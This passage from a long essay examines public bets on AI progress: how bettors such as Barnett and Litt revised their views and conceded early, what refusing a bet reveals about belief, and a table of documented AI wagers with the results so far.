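people in each group. Taking account of the credences people started with could roughly halve this number, if those starting credences correlate at about 0.7 with the later ones. If 30% of participants dropped out over five years, each group would need to begin with about 285. Five groups (cancelled, small private, large private, large public, and large private with a coin deciding the side) would need more than 1,400 people. The stakes themselves would cost the researchers nothing, since the participants would be paying one another.

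People who expect to lose may stop answering, which would make the remaining bettors look too confident. Researchers should therefore pay for every report and compare dropout on the two sides. Asking for a new credence every three months may itself prompt people to update. To test this, the researchers could ask a random half of each group to report only once a year.

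## Revising, conceding and closing a bet early

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but a few people have published their reactions as the evidence turned against their side of an AI bet. Some conceded, meaning they paid the other side before the criterion had been met or the date had passed.

### Seven milestones and two concessions

The fullest record is of a bet that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered in April 2022. They bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones, either by January 2026 at even odds or by January 2030 at 3:1 in their own favour. These odds were a poor test of the 30% claim they were answering, but they confirmed bets with two people. A reader called Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version. The person whose post provoked the offer had also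 accepted the 2026 version in a comment, but was not one of the two.

Barnett said at the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. He took it anyway because at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

Barnett first revised his estimates within months, when Google published a model that did far better than its predecessors on MATH, a collection of competition problems. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At those credences, both bets had an expected value of zero for him: 0.5 × $500 − 0.5 × $500 = $0, and 0.25 × $1,500 − 0.75 × $500 = $0.

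Barnett was more reluctant to change his mind about AI. He had downloaded the MATH problems and found that many were routine. The previous record, 6.9%, belonged to a version of GPT-2, which was already old and small. He concluded that the test was easier than he had thought, rather than that AI had become surprisingly good at mathematics, and he moved his median date for AGI forward by only a few years. He had good grounds for this, but someone looking for an excuse might have said the same thing. To find out which it was, one reader suggested replacing MATH with something as hard as Barnett had believed MATH to be, and betting again at the same odds. Barnett declined because he didn't want to do the research needed to find a good replacement.

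The larger revision came in December. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), Barnett put his median for transformative AI at 2047 and the single most likely year at around 2035. He defined the milestone as the first year in which world output grows by more than 30% from its previous peak, or an event of similar importance. He later said that his median had once been about 2070. Among his reasons were:

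- Using ChatGPT and similar models had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were not a strong barrier for them. He put this down to his own earlier ignorance rather than to a new breakthrough.
- He had built a forecasting model whose median was 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition.
- He had underestimated how much AI improves with scale, and how soon companies might spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training.
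- He now expected regulation to delay things by three to ten years instead of twenty.

In March 2023 he reviewed each milestone again and was shocked at how poorly he had reasoned about almost all of them.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in March 2023 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam | Too easy, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years | Average long since passed; harder to document for all 57 subjects |
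| A training run using $1 billion of hardware, or 10^30 operations | Certain to fall if computing kept growing at its usual pace | Very probably met on cost, though companies rarely publish the figure |
| Above 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need little insight | Met in 2024 by OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Above 80% on the hardest APPS coding problems | Wrong programs could pass the tests | Unclear, because developers moved to harder tests |
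| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Less difficult than he had been led to believe | Met in 2025 |
| A robot that unloads a dishwasher reliably | Still a sound prediction | Apparently not met under the bet's rules |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by a self-driving Tesla | He had not worked out what human-level driving meant | Not shown, since Tesla would have to count errors that a driver corrected |

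Results on MATH and the Olympiad are enough to decide both bets. AI systems first solved five of the six Olympiad problems in the middle of 2025, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt takes it as given that practically every leading model can now win a gold medal. Barnett and Besiroglu would therefore have lost the 2026 bet a few months early and the 2030 bet years early.

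Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He did not think he had lost yet, but he paid because he expected to lose, saw little point in winning on a technicality, and preferred to settle the matter. When a reader called two of the milestones almost certain, Barnett replied that this was overconfident, because GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU was an average and the bet required more than 80% on every subject. He did not ask Besiroglu to join him in conceding, and Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December 2023.

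Conceding early costs money. Let *w* be the bettor's remaining chance of winning, *a* their stake and *b* their possible winnings. Keeping the bet has an expected value of *wb* − (1 − *w*)*a*, and conceding is worth −*a*, so conceding gives up *w*(*a* + *b*). If Barnett still had a 10% chance of winning each bet, he and Besiroglu could expect to gain 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $300 by waiting. They would also have kept the use of their $1,000 until the deadlines.

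After the concession, one reader told Barnett that he should now accept the original claim and expect extremely dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that it depended on the milestone. His median for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, but it was still 2047 if AGI meant a radical change in the human condition.

Barnett and Besiroglu both later bet on the other side. In July 2023 Barnett made his bets on explosive growth with Ted Sanders and Bryan Caplan. At 4:1 odds, he needs a credence above 20% to expect a profit, if money keeps its value. That is consistent with a median forecast only a few years after the 2043 deadline. Besiroglu bet on rapid progress in mathematics in March 2025, and this time his opponent conceded.

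### Litt and the *Annals of Mathematics*

Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize now builds training environments for AI, proposed the bet to Litt in a discussion on X. Litt works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto, and had been criticising exaggerated claims about AI. He staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, which implied a 25% chance that Besiroglu would win. Litt thought AI was quite likely to be *involved* in a top paper by 2030, but quite unlikely to write one alone.

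The terms set out in Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, required the best AI to be able, by March 2030, to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal. It had to do new research without detailed mathematical guidance, using at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, who would judge the result, took the bet to be about a repeatable ability and the budget to be a rough estimate of what such a paper costs when a top mathematician writes it. He added that if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself, that should probably settle the question at once.

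Litt's opinion changed over roughly a year. In July 2025, after AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, he called the result immensely impressive but urged caution. Willison (2025) reproduces his argument that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while serious research takes months or years. Litt listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the remaining obstacles.

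By February 2026 he had changed his mind, and Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I now expect to lose this bet." If he had accepted the terms in the hope of profit, his credence that he would lose had at least doubled, from below 25% to above 50%. At 50%, his side of the bet had an expected value of 0.5 × $250 − 0.5 × $750 = −$250. He also admitted that he had misjudged what existing models could do, though he thought this had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content.

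Litt then conceded, although the date is uncertain. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, an interview published on 10 August 2026, puts the concession in the previous week and links it to ten mathematical results that OpenAI had announced on 1 August. But next to his account of conceding, the interview embeds one of his posts, which has an ID number that dates it to 4 May. If that post was the concession, the August results can't have prompted it. Either way, he paid more than three years before the deadline.

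Litt thought no AI had yet met the criterion, but he expected one to do so very soon. He told Be Giant he had been wrong because AI had acquired some of the abilities it lacked more easily than he expected and had turned out not to need others. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but AI was doing excellent work in a small part of mathematics, where its enormous knowledge made up for human skills it still lacked.

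The terms had left this kind of case open. In the comments on the market, Litt had asked what should happen if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, and had said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the situation was unclear. He was the judge of his own bet and could have spent years insisting on a stricter reading.

Later events suggest that he was right to give up. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that finding all ten August solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computing at list prices. However, people helped the model write up the arguments, and most of the problems were outside number theory. OpenAI's October results come closer to the bet's terms. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that one model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and produced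 372 groups of results. It used an average of three hours' computing per solution. The results included work in algebraic number theory and a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, although that step took more than one prompt. This looks like the cheap and repeatable ability that the bet described, if Litt thinks the number theory papers are good enough.

In November the Riemann hypothesis itself was proved. Litt's remark about it doesn't quite apply, because the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked on the proof with Anthropic's Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code instead of a conventional paper, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

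### Revising without conceding

Remmelt Ellen bet Marcus Abramovitch that there would be an AI market crash, and stands to win $25,000 or lose $5,000. He kept the bet after halving his credence in a crash to one in eight, which turned his expected gain of $2,500 into an expected loss of $1,250. He published the new credence even though it made his bet look like a mistake.

Ellen had no reason to concede. Paying now would cost him $5,000 for certain, while by his own numbers keeping the bet costs him only $1,250 on average. He always thought he would probably lose, so unlike Litt he can't show that he has changed his mind by announcing that he expects to lose. He can show it only by publishing his credence. In late 2026 the bet still appears to be open. AI shares fell sharply in early November, the sort of news Ellen needs, but one sell-off is a weak reason to return to 25%.

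### What four bettors can show

Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt did not wait for their deadlines, and Ellen spoke up, although all four were acting against their own financial interest. Barnett and Litt also explained in detail what they had misunderstood, when they could have said that they were unlucky. We would not expect this if holding a bet made people strongly resistant to evidence, and the experiments also gave little sign of such resistance.

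Still, the bettors might have moved sooner without a bet. One of the reasons Barnett gave in December 2022 was that almost everyone else had already been moving towards shorter timelines. He also thought in hindsight that he should have trusted his own model, which predicted human-level language models by 2030. Both remarks suggest that he was slow to change his mind, but they don't show whether the bet was the cause, since he had held long timelines before making it.

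He felt some pressure to stay consistent. He worried that people would use a loss to say he had been deeply wrong, and he disliked becoming known as "a long AI timelines guy". But his audience rewarded him for changing his mind. Readers gave 143 points to the post with his new timeline and 132 to his concession post, compared with 200 for the original offer. Someone whose followers would see a concession as a betrayal might behave differently.

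The sums were mostly small. Barnett and Besiroglu had $1,000 at risk between them, and Litt had $750. Ellen's $5,000 is larger, but he could revise his estimate without paying anything. None of them risked as much as Andrew Ho, who will lose $200,000 if US growth rises sharply.

People who never revise their views rarely publish retrospectives. Suppose forty people hold bets that are going badly, and ten of them update as they should. If eight of those ten write about their bets but only one of the other thirty does, a reader will find nine accounts and conclude that eight in nine bettors are open-minded, when only one in four is.

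All four had bet that AI would advance more slowly or that its boom would collapse, and AI did better than they expected. We can't infer from their behaviour how short-timeline bettors would act during a slow year. A short-timeline bettor also has less reason to concede early, because a milestone can still arrive in the last month, whereas a long-timeline bettor has lost for good once it is reached.

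### Terms that make it easier to update

Bettors can write some protection against stubbornness into the terms, most simply by setting a fixed review date. On the same day each year, both parties publish their current credence, the evidence that changed it most, and what they would expect to see in the coming year if they were wrong. Barnett and Litt revised when they chose to, so between their announcements an onlooker couldn't tell whether they had no news or didn't want to discuss it. With a fixed date, onlookers would notice a missing report, and even bettors who never change their minds would leave a record. The forecasting tournaments also give some reason to think that frequent revision improves accuracy.

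A yearly report takes perhaps an hour, but the parties may feel they have to defend a number once it is public. They can avoid this by sending their reports to a friend who publishes them all when the bet ends, although onlookers learn nothing until then. Unlike a plain review, Besiroglu's staged settlement makes money depend on the reports, which gives people a reason to misstate them.

**Buyouts.** A bettor who has changed sides may want to pay something and leave. The parties will find it surprisingly hard to agree on a price at that point. Let *T* be the total of both stakes, *a* Ellen's stake, *p* his credence in a crash and *q* Abramovitch's. The bet is worth *pT* − *a* to Ellen and *a* − *qT* to Abramovitch. Together that makes

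(*p* − *q*)*T*,

which is positive as long as Ellen thinks a crash is more likely than Abramovitch does. If Abramovitch still gives it 4%, he values his side at $5,000 − 0.04 × $30,000 = $3,800 and won't release Ellen for less. Ellen would pay at most $1,250. Halving his credence wasn't enough to make a deal possible, and if both care only about expected profit, no price will suit them until his credence has fallen all the way to 4%.

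The parties need to agree on the buyout rule at the start, preferably by tying it to a number that neither controls. For example, either party could leave at any time by paying or collecting the difference between the current price on a prediction market and the original implied probability, multiplied by the total stakes. In spring 2026, traders in the market that Besiroglu had opened on the Litt bet put the chance of an *Annals*-quality paper at 63%. Under this rule, Litt could have left then for (0.63 − 0.25) × $1,000 = $380, about half of what he eventually paid. Leaving when the price was 40% would have cost him $150.

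Like the tournaments, and unlike an ordinary bet, the rule therefore pays people to notice bad news before others do. That market would have been a poor choice, though, because Litt judges the result and a hint from him could move the price. Buyouts also make bluffing cheaper, since a bluffer can get attention for the bet and leave a week later. Banning buyouts in the first year would prevent most of this.

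**Reversing a concession.** One of the people who had bet against Barnett accepted his early payment but reserved the right to reverse the decision and return the money if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor", presumably meaning slower progress. This removes most of the cost of conceding. If Barnett still had a 10% chance of winning the even-odds bet, a final concession would cost him $100 in expected value, while a reversible one would cost him only the use of the money for a few years.

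A clause like this, which makes a concession reversible, lets people concede when they are 90% sure instead of waiting until they are certain. But it also makes the concession a weaker statement, and somebody has to keep checking the milestones until the deadline. The clause works best when a stranger can look up whether the criterion has been met. In the Litt bet, the man who conceded would also have had to decide later whether to take his concession back.

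**Post-mortems.** *Betting with Mandatory Post-Mortem* describes a bet in which the loser had to pay and also write at least 500 words to a group chat explaining why they had been wrong. The argument for the rule is that most bets are too small for the money to hurt, while writing for one's peers takes thought and makes the mistake easier to remember. Onlookers learn much more from the explanation than from knowing who won. If the loser still doesn't fully agree with the winner, the explanation may also reveal a disagreement that the two can bet on next.

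Barnett wrote his retrospective without any such obligation. It showed that several of the tests had been weak, which anyone drafting a similar bet would want to know. If he had just announced that he had lost, readers would have inferred only that AI had moved fast.

One objection is that a loser may change their mind too much after a single result. Suppose two people disagree about how often some kind of event happens. One estimates 40%, as if they had seen it happen in 4 of 10 cases, and the other estimates 60%, as if they had seen it in 6 of 10. They bet on the next case, and the event happens. The loser should now estimate 5 in 11, or 45%, and the winner 7 in 11, or 64%. If their views rested on three times as much experience, the loser should move only from 40% to 42%. Either shift is too small to justify an essay praising the winner's outlook.

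The objection is weaker if the loser gave long odds. Someone who staked $5 to win $1 had to be at least 83% sure of winning to expect to break even, and can't dismiss the loss as an ordinary surprise. It is also weaker for bets that last for years, because by the end the parties will have seen a lot of evidence besides the result. Litt's explanation, for example, drew on a year and a half of progress in mathematics.

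Hindsight is harder to deal with, since a loser can always find a respectable reason for losing afterwards. One reader suggested a "pre-mortem", in which both sides write down at the start what they would conclude if they lost, then compare it with what they say later. Another wanted the winner to write something too, because the two sides sometimes find they bet on the wrong thing, and the winner knows best whether they deserved to win.

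The main reasons to keep stakes small enough to lose calmly are practical. The theory of wishful thinking also predicts more bias as the stake grows, but the experiments are too small to confirm it. Litt told Be Giant that he would have preferred to win for financial reasons, but that his loss was probably better for science. That is easier to say with $750 at stake than with a house. The person who took the other side of Barnett's even-odds bet might have found a loss easy to accept for the same reason. A useful test is whether the bettor could pay tomorrow without discussing it at home or changing any plans.

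Keeping the stake small conflicts with the case for betting at least 10% of one's income, because a small stake does little to deter exaggeration. Requiring bettors to publish a credence every year and explain a loss in writing can partly make up for this. They then have a reason not to exaggerate even if the bet is for $100, and can still afford to concede as soon as the evidence warrants it.

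## What a refusal to bet says about belief

Barnett, Litt and Ellen agreed to bet, but most people who argue in public about AI timelines never do. Some turn down bets that look favorable given their own stated views. Critics infer that they don't believe what they say.

### Fools and knaves

Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2016 that he used to think people who bet were fools and now thinks people who don't bet are knaves. He added there in 2021 that anyone who refuses to bet at all knows deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. If you are right about a disputed fact, you will profit by betting against someone who denies it, so refusing to bet needs an explanation.

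Dislike of risk is the obvious reason to refuse a bet, and a reader raised it at once. Others answered that even a very cautious person should accept some odds on a claim they are nearly sure of, and that many people who plead caution own shares, which are also risky. One reader had asked people who had just claimed to be certain to give him 10:1 odds on a $10 bet, and found it "like pulling teeth". People who dislike the size of a bet can make a counteroffer, so a flat refusal looks worse than haggling.

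Another reader argued that if you won't risk a little of your own money on a claim, you shouldn't ask the government to act on it. This is a fair complaint about people who say they are certain, but a modest probability can justify a policy. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035 should refuse an even bet that it will, because they would expect to lose 80 cents per dollar staked. They can still want strict safety laws, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

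Caplan's main evidence about AI pessimists is how few have accepted his terms. He writes that Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples", but none of them tried to make the same bet between 2017 and Colbourn's bet in 2026. He also thinks that pessimists who took their own view seriously would borrow heavily. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes a similar complaint from the psychologist Paul Bloom. Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that AI was 99% likely to wipe out humanity within about ten years, and asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education. The professor avoided the question, and Bloom suspected that the professor's belief had no effect on how he lived.

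### Grilo's standing offer

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (January 2025), Grilo offered an even bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, to people with much shorter timelines than the median AI expert. He would pay if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028, and collect if it didn't. He had also messaged prominent people who worry about AI, without success. A day after posting the offer, he wrote that people were probably not taking it because they "do not actually believe in short AI timelines".

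One day is a short time to wait for someone to accept a bet. Accepting this one also required more than believing in short timelines. Metaculus defined superintelligent AI as AI that can do anything humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans, if necessary by designing other machines to do it. Its examples include making Nobel-worthy discoveries, serving food and competing at the top level in physical sports. Someone who expects AI to automate every office job by 2028, but doubts that robots will be beating professional footballers by then, should refuse the bet.

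People who did expect superintelligence by then also had to consider whether they would be paid and whether the money would still be useful. Suppose a bettor gives superintelligence a 50% chance by the deadline and thinks Grilo would pay in 80% of those cases. On a $10,000 stake, the bettor would expect to lose $1,000 (0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1 of the stake). Grilo was willing to choose a later date to offset this risk. If the bettor gave superintelligence a 60% chance by the new date, they would expect to gain $800 (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08 of the stake). Grilo accepted that no date would work for someone pessimistic enough about being paid.

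A reader called Pivocajs was that pessimistic. As he saw it, either superintelligence would arrive and he would be dead with $10,000, or it would not and he would owe $10,000. He suggested that Grilo pay him $10,000 immediately and collect a larger sum in January 2029 if he was still alive. He would not promise $20,000, but he would start to consider $15,000. Ignoring interest, those repayments break even at credences of 50% and 33%. His counteroffer therefore gives at least a rough idea of what he believes, which a silent refusal would not have done.

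Settling the bet by a Metaculus question gave anyone betting against Grilo more ways to lose. Metaculus might recognise only in 2030 that superintelligence had existed since 2027, or it might close down or remove the question. In each case Grilo could collect despite being wrong about AI. Suppose a bettor is 60% sure that superintelligence will arrive in time, 90% sure that the question will survive, and 80% sure that Metaculus will resolve it before the deadline if both happen. The chance of winning is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%, which is low enough to turn a good bet into a bad one.

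Another reader noticed that the question measures the time between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence, so a dispute about the weaker form could prevent a clear result. Grilo replied that nobody would pay if the question resolved ambiguously, and that he was willing to cancel the bet if Metaculus changed the criteria. Neither provision covers a correct answer that comes too late.

Yanni Kyriacos asked what kind of person would think that a $10,000 bet with Grilo was a better way to help AI go well than donating the money. He thought that even as a signal, the bet would work better against someone more prominent. Grilo answered that a bet moves donations from the loser's favourite causes to the winner's, so it should appeal to anyone who thinks AI safety charities do much more good than the animal welfare charities he favours. This argument holds only if donations in 2029 are as useful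 as donations now, which people with short timelines often doubt.

### Savings under the threat of nuclear war

Some people reply to Caplan by asking whether everyone who feared nuclear war was a hypocrite for not making extreme financial decisions. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that 52% of Americans told Gallup at the end of 1983 that a world war within ten years was at least 50% likely. They did not all empty their savings accounts, so by Caplan's standard half the country was insincere.

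But fear of war does seem to have affected saving. Using telephone surveys from 1990, Russett and Slemrod found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running their savings down. The relationship remained after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compared 20 countries in the early 1980s. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10% higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. An effect that large, estimated from so few countries, probably reflects other national differences too.

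The comparison helps both sides, because it shows that people can sincerely expect a disaster without borrowing as much as they can, but also suggests that sincere fear affects behaviour somewhat. A better test of AI pessimists would be whether they save less than similar people who aren't worried. Kokotajlo would pass, at least in a small way. He has said that his family has deliberately not paid off its student loans, and that he financed a car over as long a period as possible when he could have paid cash. He also said he would accept a cheap $10,000 loan but had not looked for one.

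There are sensible reasons for such small adjustments. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that even people who know they are dying change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. Someone who expects a catastrophe may also be wrong about the year, or unsure what kind to prepare for. Spending their pension on a last big trip will also make it harder to persuade a politician to take them seriously. One reader added that someone who thinks the world has a 95% chance of ending should still plan for the other 5%, because that is when retirement savings will matter. This is a good reason to keep some savings, but hardly a reason to save exactly as much as before.

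### Careers as stakes

Many people who work on AI safety say they have already put up a stake. When someone suggested that pessimists should borrow, one forum member replied that he had taken a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on the problem and had started spending more. If there is no danger, he won't recover the lost pay.

*Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who says it is a mistake to judge the risk of a bet without looking at everything else the bettor owns. A bet that offsets another risk may not reflect the bettor's beliefs at all. People like Helm-Burger already lose if AI is slow, and a bet on short timelines adds to that risk. Those who have given up the most for their beliefs may therefore be the most likely to refuse such a bet.

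Cowen and Smith concluded that portfolios reveal beliefs and bets mostly reveal personality. Caplan replied, in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, that if this were true, Cowen and Smith should be able to tell what a random person believes from their portfolio. His objection also applies to inferring beliefs from careers, since a pay cut like Helm-Burger's is weak evidence of someone's AI timeline.

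In *Some points on betting*, Dourado takes a position between the two. He agrees that everyone already has a large stake in their own success, and that betting on their beliefs adds to that risk. But he thinks the expected winnings should often outweigh the added risk, so onlookers can still learn something from a refusal. He also worries that if everyone expected people to bet, many would repeat conventional opinions to avoid being challenged.

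Prominent people have a further reason to refuse. Sumner wrote on Econlib that winning a bet against Elon Musk would be "a nightmare", because hostile readers of his blog would demand bets of their own and taunt him if he declined. He also thinks economists should be judged on whether their policies work rather than on their forecasts. He claims to know how to prevent big swings in national spending, but not to be good at predicting them.

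Cowen, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, argues that science, business and journalism have long succeeded mostly without personal bets, relying on other ways of giving people a stake in their ideas. Robin Hanson responds that these institutions also tolerate a lot of hypocrisy. Both can be right, but if honest people in most fields rarely bet, we would expect almost anyone to refuse.

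### How much a refusal should change an onlooker's mind

What matters is how much more often insincere people refuse than sincere ones. Call someone sincere if they really hold the credence they state. Suppose that 90% of sincere people and 98% of insincere people would refuse a particular offer, and that an onlooker starts out thinking a speaker is 50% likely to be sincere. After a refusal, that probability becomes

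0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98) ≈ 48%.

After an acceptance, the onlooker's probability becomes 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or about 83%. The ratio of the two chances is called the likelihood ratio. For an acceptance it is 0.10/0.02, or 5. For a refusal it is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, which is so close to 1 that the onlooker learns almost nothing.

Better terms change these numbers because they remove honest reasons for refusing. The percentages in the first two columns below are invented.

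| Offer | Sincere people who refuse | Insincere people who refuse | Chance of sincerity after a refusal | Chance of sincerity after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor terms | 90% | 98% | 48% | 83% |
| Better odds | 60% | 95% | 39% | 89% |
| Better odds, a clear criterion and payment at the start | 20% | 90% | 18% | 89% |
| Odds so good that doubters profit too | 5% | 40% | 11% | 61% |

In the last row, a refusal reveals more than in the other rows, but an acceptance reveals less. Suppose someone says 60% but privately believes 20%. At an implied probability of 10%, they would expect to profit at either credence and should accept. At 40%, they should accept only if they really believe 60%. A challenger who wants to expose a bluff should therefore choose odds with an implied probability between the stated credence and the suspected one.

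Grilo's inference was about a whole group of people, but a group's refusal is much stronger evidence than one person's only if its members decide independently. If 50 people with short timelines read an offer and decide independently, the chance that nobody accepts is 0.9^50, or 0.5%, if they are all sincere and 0.98^50, or 36%, if none of them is. An onlooker who began at 50% should then think it only about 1% likely that the group is sincere. But the decisions are not independent. If sincere people wouldn't be able to use their winnings, all 50 have the same good reason to refuse, and the other 49 refusals add little evidence to the first.

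There is some evidence that a bet's terms affect whether people accept it. Three people with short timelines took the growth bet described by Marginal Revolution, at 4:1 odds, within about two days. They needed a credence of 20% to break even, compared with 50% for Grilo's offer, although the two bets were about different events. Colbourn accepted Grilo's 2024 bet on extinction, which paid him at the start. He had earlier remarked, in the discussion recorded in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, that a bet against someone outside effective altruism would be a stronger signal.

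People also refuse bets they think are profitable. In the comments on *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* (2025), Grilo suggested staking $12,000 against another member's $4,000. The member agreed that the odds favoured him but declined. He had no strong view on short timelines, expected financial markets to offer better odds on something so unlikely, and thought a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion.

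Accepting a bet can also mislead others about what someone believes. Manheim bet $1,000 against Grilo's $2,000 that US unemployment would pass 8% by about the middle of 2027. He thought the terms were close to fair and accepted mainly to put his pessimism on record. His reasons for pessimism included a possible recession as well as AI. He also noted that the money would be worth more to him if he was right, which makes the bet partly a hedge of the kind Smith described.

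### Sceptics who decline good odds

Long-timeline bettors should face the same test, which is harder for them in one respect because they can't argue that their winnings would be worthless.

People can refuse a bet for reasons other than doubting their stated views. Grilo had sound reasons to decline Greenblatt's $50,000 bet, including the size of his savings. If we applied Grilo's own inference from refusal to disbelief, we would wrongly conclude that he doesn't believe in long timelines.

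One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the chance of AGI within a decade at much less than 0.05%. He calls a bet against it "free money" and would accept large sums, but he doubts that such bets are legal or enforceable, and worries that a stranger would disappear without paying. Another member pointed out that people with very low credences also have to consider that whoever judges the bet might make a mistake. At 0.05%, the writer should be willing to risk up to $1,999 to win $1. If the judge has a 2% chance of being wrong, whether or not AGI arrives, the writer's chance of losing rises to about 2.05%, and he should risk no more than about $48. Refusing to offer 1,000:1 would therefore be weak evidence of what he believes.

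Suppose instead that someone offers him even odds, $1,000 against $1,000 for ten years, with both sides keeping their money until the end. With the same 2% chance of a wrong verdict, and a 3% chance each year that the opponent becomes unable or unwilling to pay, his expected gain is still about 0.98 × 0.74 × $1,000 − 0.02 × $1,000, or roughly $700. He might reasonably decide that $700 in ten years isn't worth the trouble of drafting terms. That trouble would be a much weaker excuse at $50,000 a side, with an opponent who puts up collateral and a lawyer who confirms that the contract is enforceable. If he could afford the loss and still refused, onlookers would have good reason to doubt that he believes his 0.05% figure.

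## What the record of AI bets shows about calibration

Refusing a bet reveals little about what someone believes, but accepted bets eventually have winners, so a collection of them might show whose probabilities deserve trust. The table lists the best-documented public bets on AI and omits offers that no one is known to have accepted, such as deBoer's. In each row, the person named first wins if the event happens, and the stakes are listed in the same order.

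| Agreed | Event and deadline | For v against | Stakes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A computer passes a long Turing test by 2029 | Kurzweil v Kapor | $20,000 in total, even | Open |
| 2022 | AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky v Christiano | No money; 16% v 8% | Yudkowsky won, July 2025 |
| 2022 | Two of seven AI milestones by January 2026 | Tomás B. v Barnett and Besiroglu | $500 v $500 | Conceded in 2023 |
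| 2022 | The same, by January 2030 | Helm-Burger v Barnett and Besiroglu | $1,500 v $500 | Conceded in 2023 |
| 2022 | AI draws three of five described scenes by June 2025 | Alexander v Vitor | $100 v $100 | Alexander won |
| 2023 | AI gets As on five of six economics exams by January 2029 | Barnett v Caplan | $500 v $500 | Open; Caplan expects to lose |
| 2023 | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2026 | A LessWrong member v Michael Vassar | $500 on AI | Apparently met, July 2025 |
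| 2024 | AI does eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Brundage v Marcus | $20,000 v $2,000 | Open |
| 2025 | AI writes *Annals*-quality mathematics by March 2030 | Besiroglu v Litt | $250 v $750 | Litt conceded in 2026 |
| 2023 | World output or energy use 30% above its peak by 2043 | Barnett v Sanders | $1,000 v $4,000 in shares | Open |
| 2023 | World output 30% above its peak by 2043 | Barnett v Caplan | $500 v $2,000 in shares | Open |
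| About 2025 | World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | Karnofsky v Caplan | $1,000 v $5,000 | Open |
| 2025 | US unemployment above 8% by about mid-2027 | Manheim v Grilo | $1,000 v $2,000 | Open |
| 2025 | AI market crash by the end of 2026 | Ellen v Abramovitch | $5,000 v $25,000 | Ellen can no longer win |
| 2026 | US output per head 15% above its peak by the end of 2033 | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v Moll and Ho | $60,000 v $240,000 | Open |
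| 2017 | AI ends the world before 2030 | Yudkowsky v Caplan | Caplan paid $100; $200 due if the world survives | Open |
| 2024 | Human extinction by the end of 2027 | Colbourn v Grilo | Grilo paid €10,000; €20,000 due | Open |
| 2026 | The world ends before 2030 | Colbourn v Caplan | Caplan paid $250; $500 due | Open |

Of the nine bets on what AI can do, six are over, and the person who bet on AI won all six. Three bets that the earlier sections have not described show why this record is hard to interpret.

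### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued about whether AI progress would be smooth or abrupt. They had trouble finding any event before the end of the world on which they clearly disagreed, but settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school mathematicians.

Christiano, who had attended the 2008 Olympiad, first thought an AI gold by 2025 was out of reach. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he raised his estimate to 8% within the week. He gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem on any of the papers. Yudkowsky's estimate for gold was "at least 16%".

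They bet no money. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), they staked "epistemic credit", meaning the weight an onlooker should give each man's opinion. Suppose the onlooker starts by trusting them equally. After the result, the onlooker multiplies each man's weight by the probability he had given to what happened:

- If AI wins gold, the weights become 0.16 to 0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.
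- If it doesn't, they become 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour.

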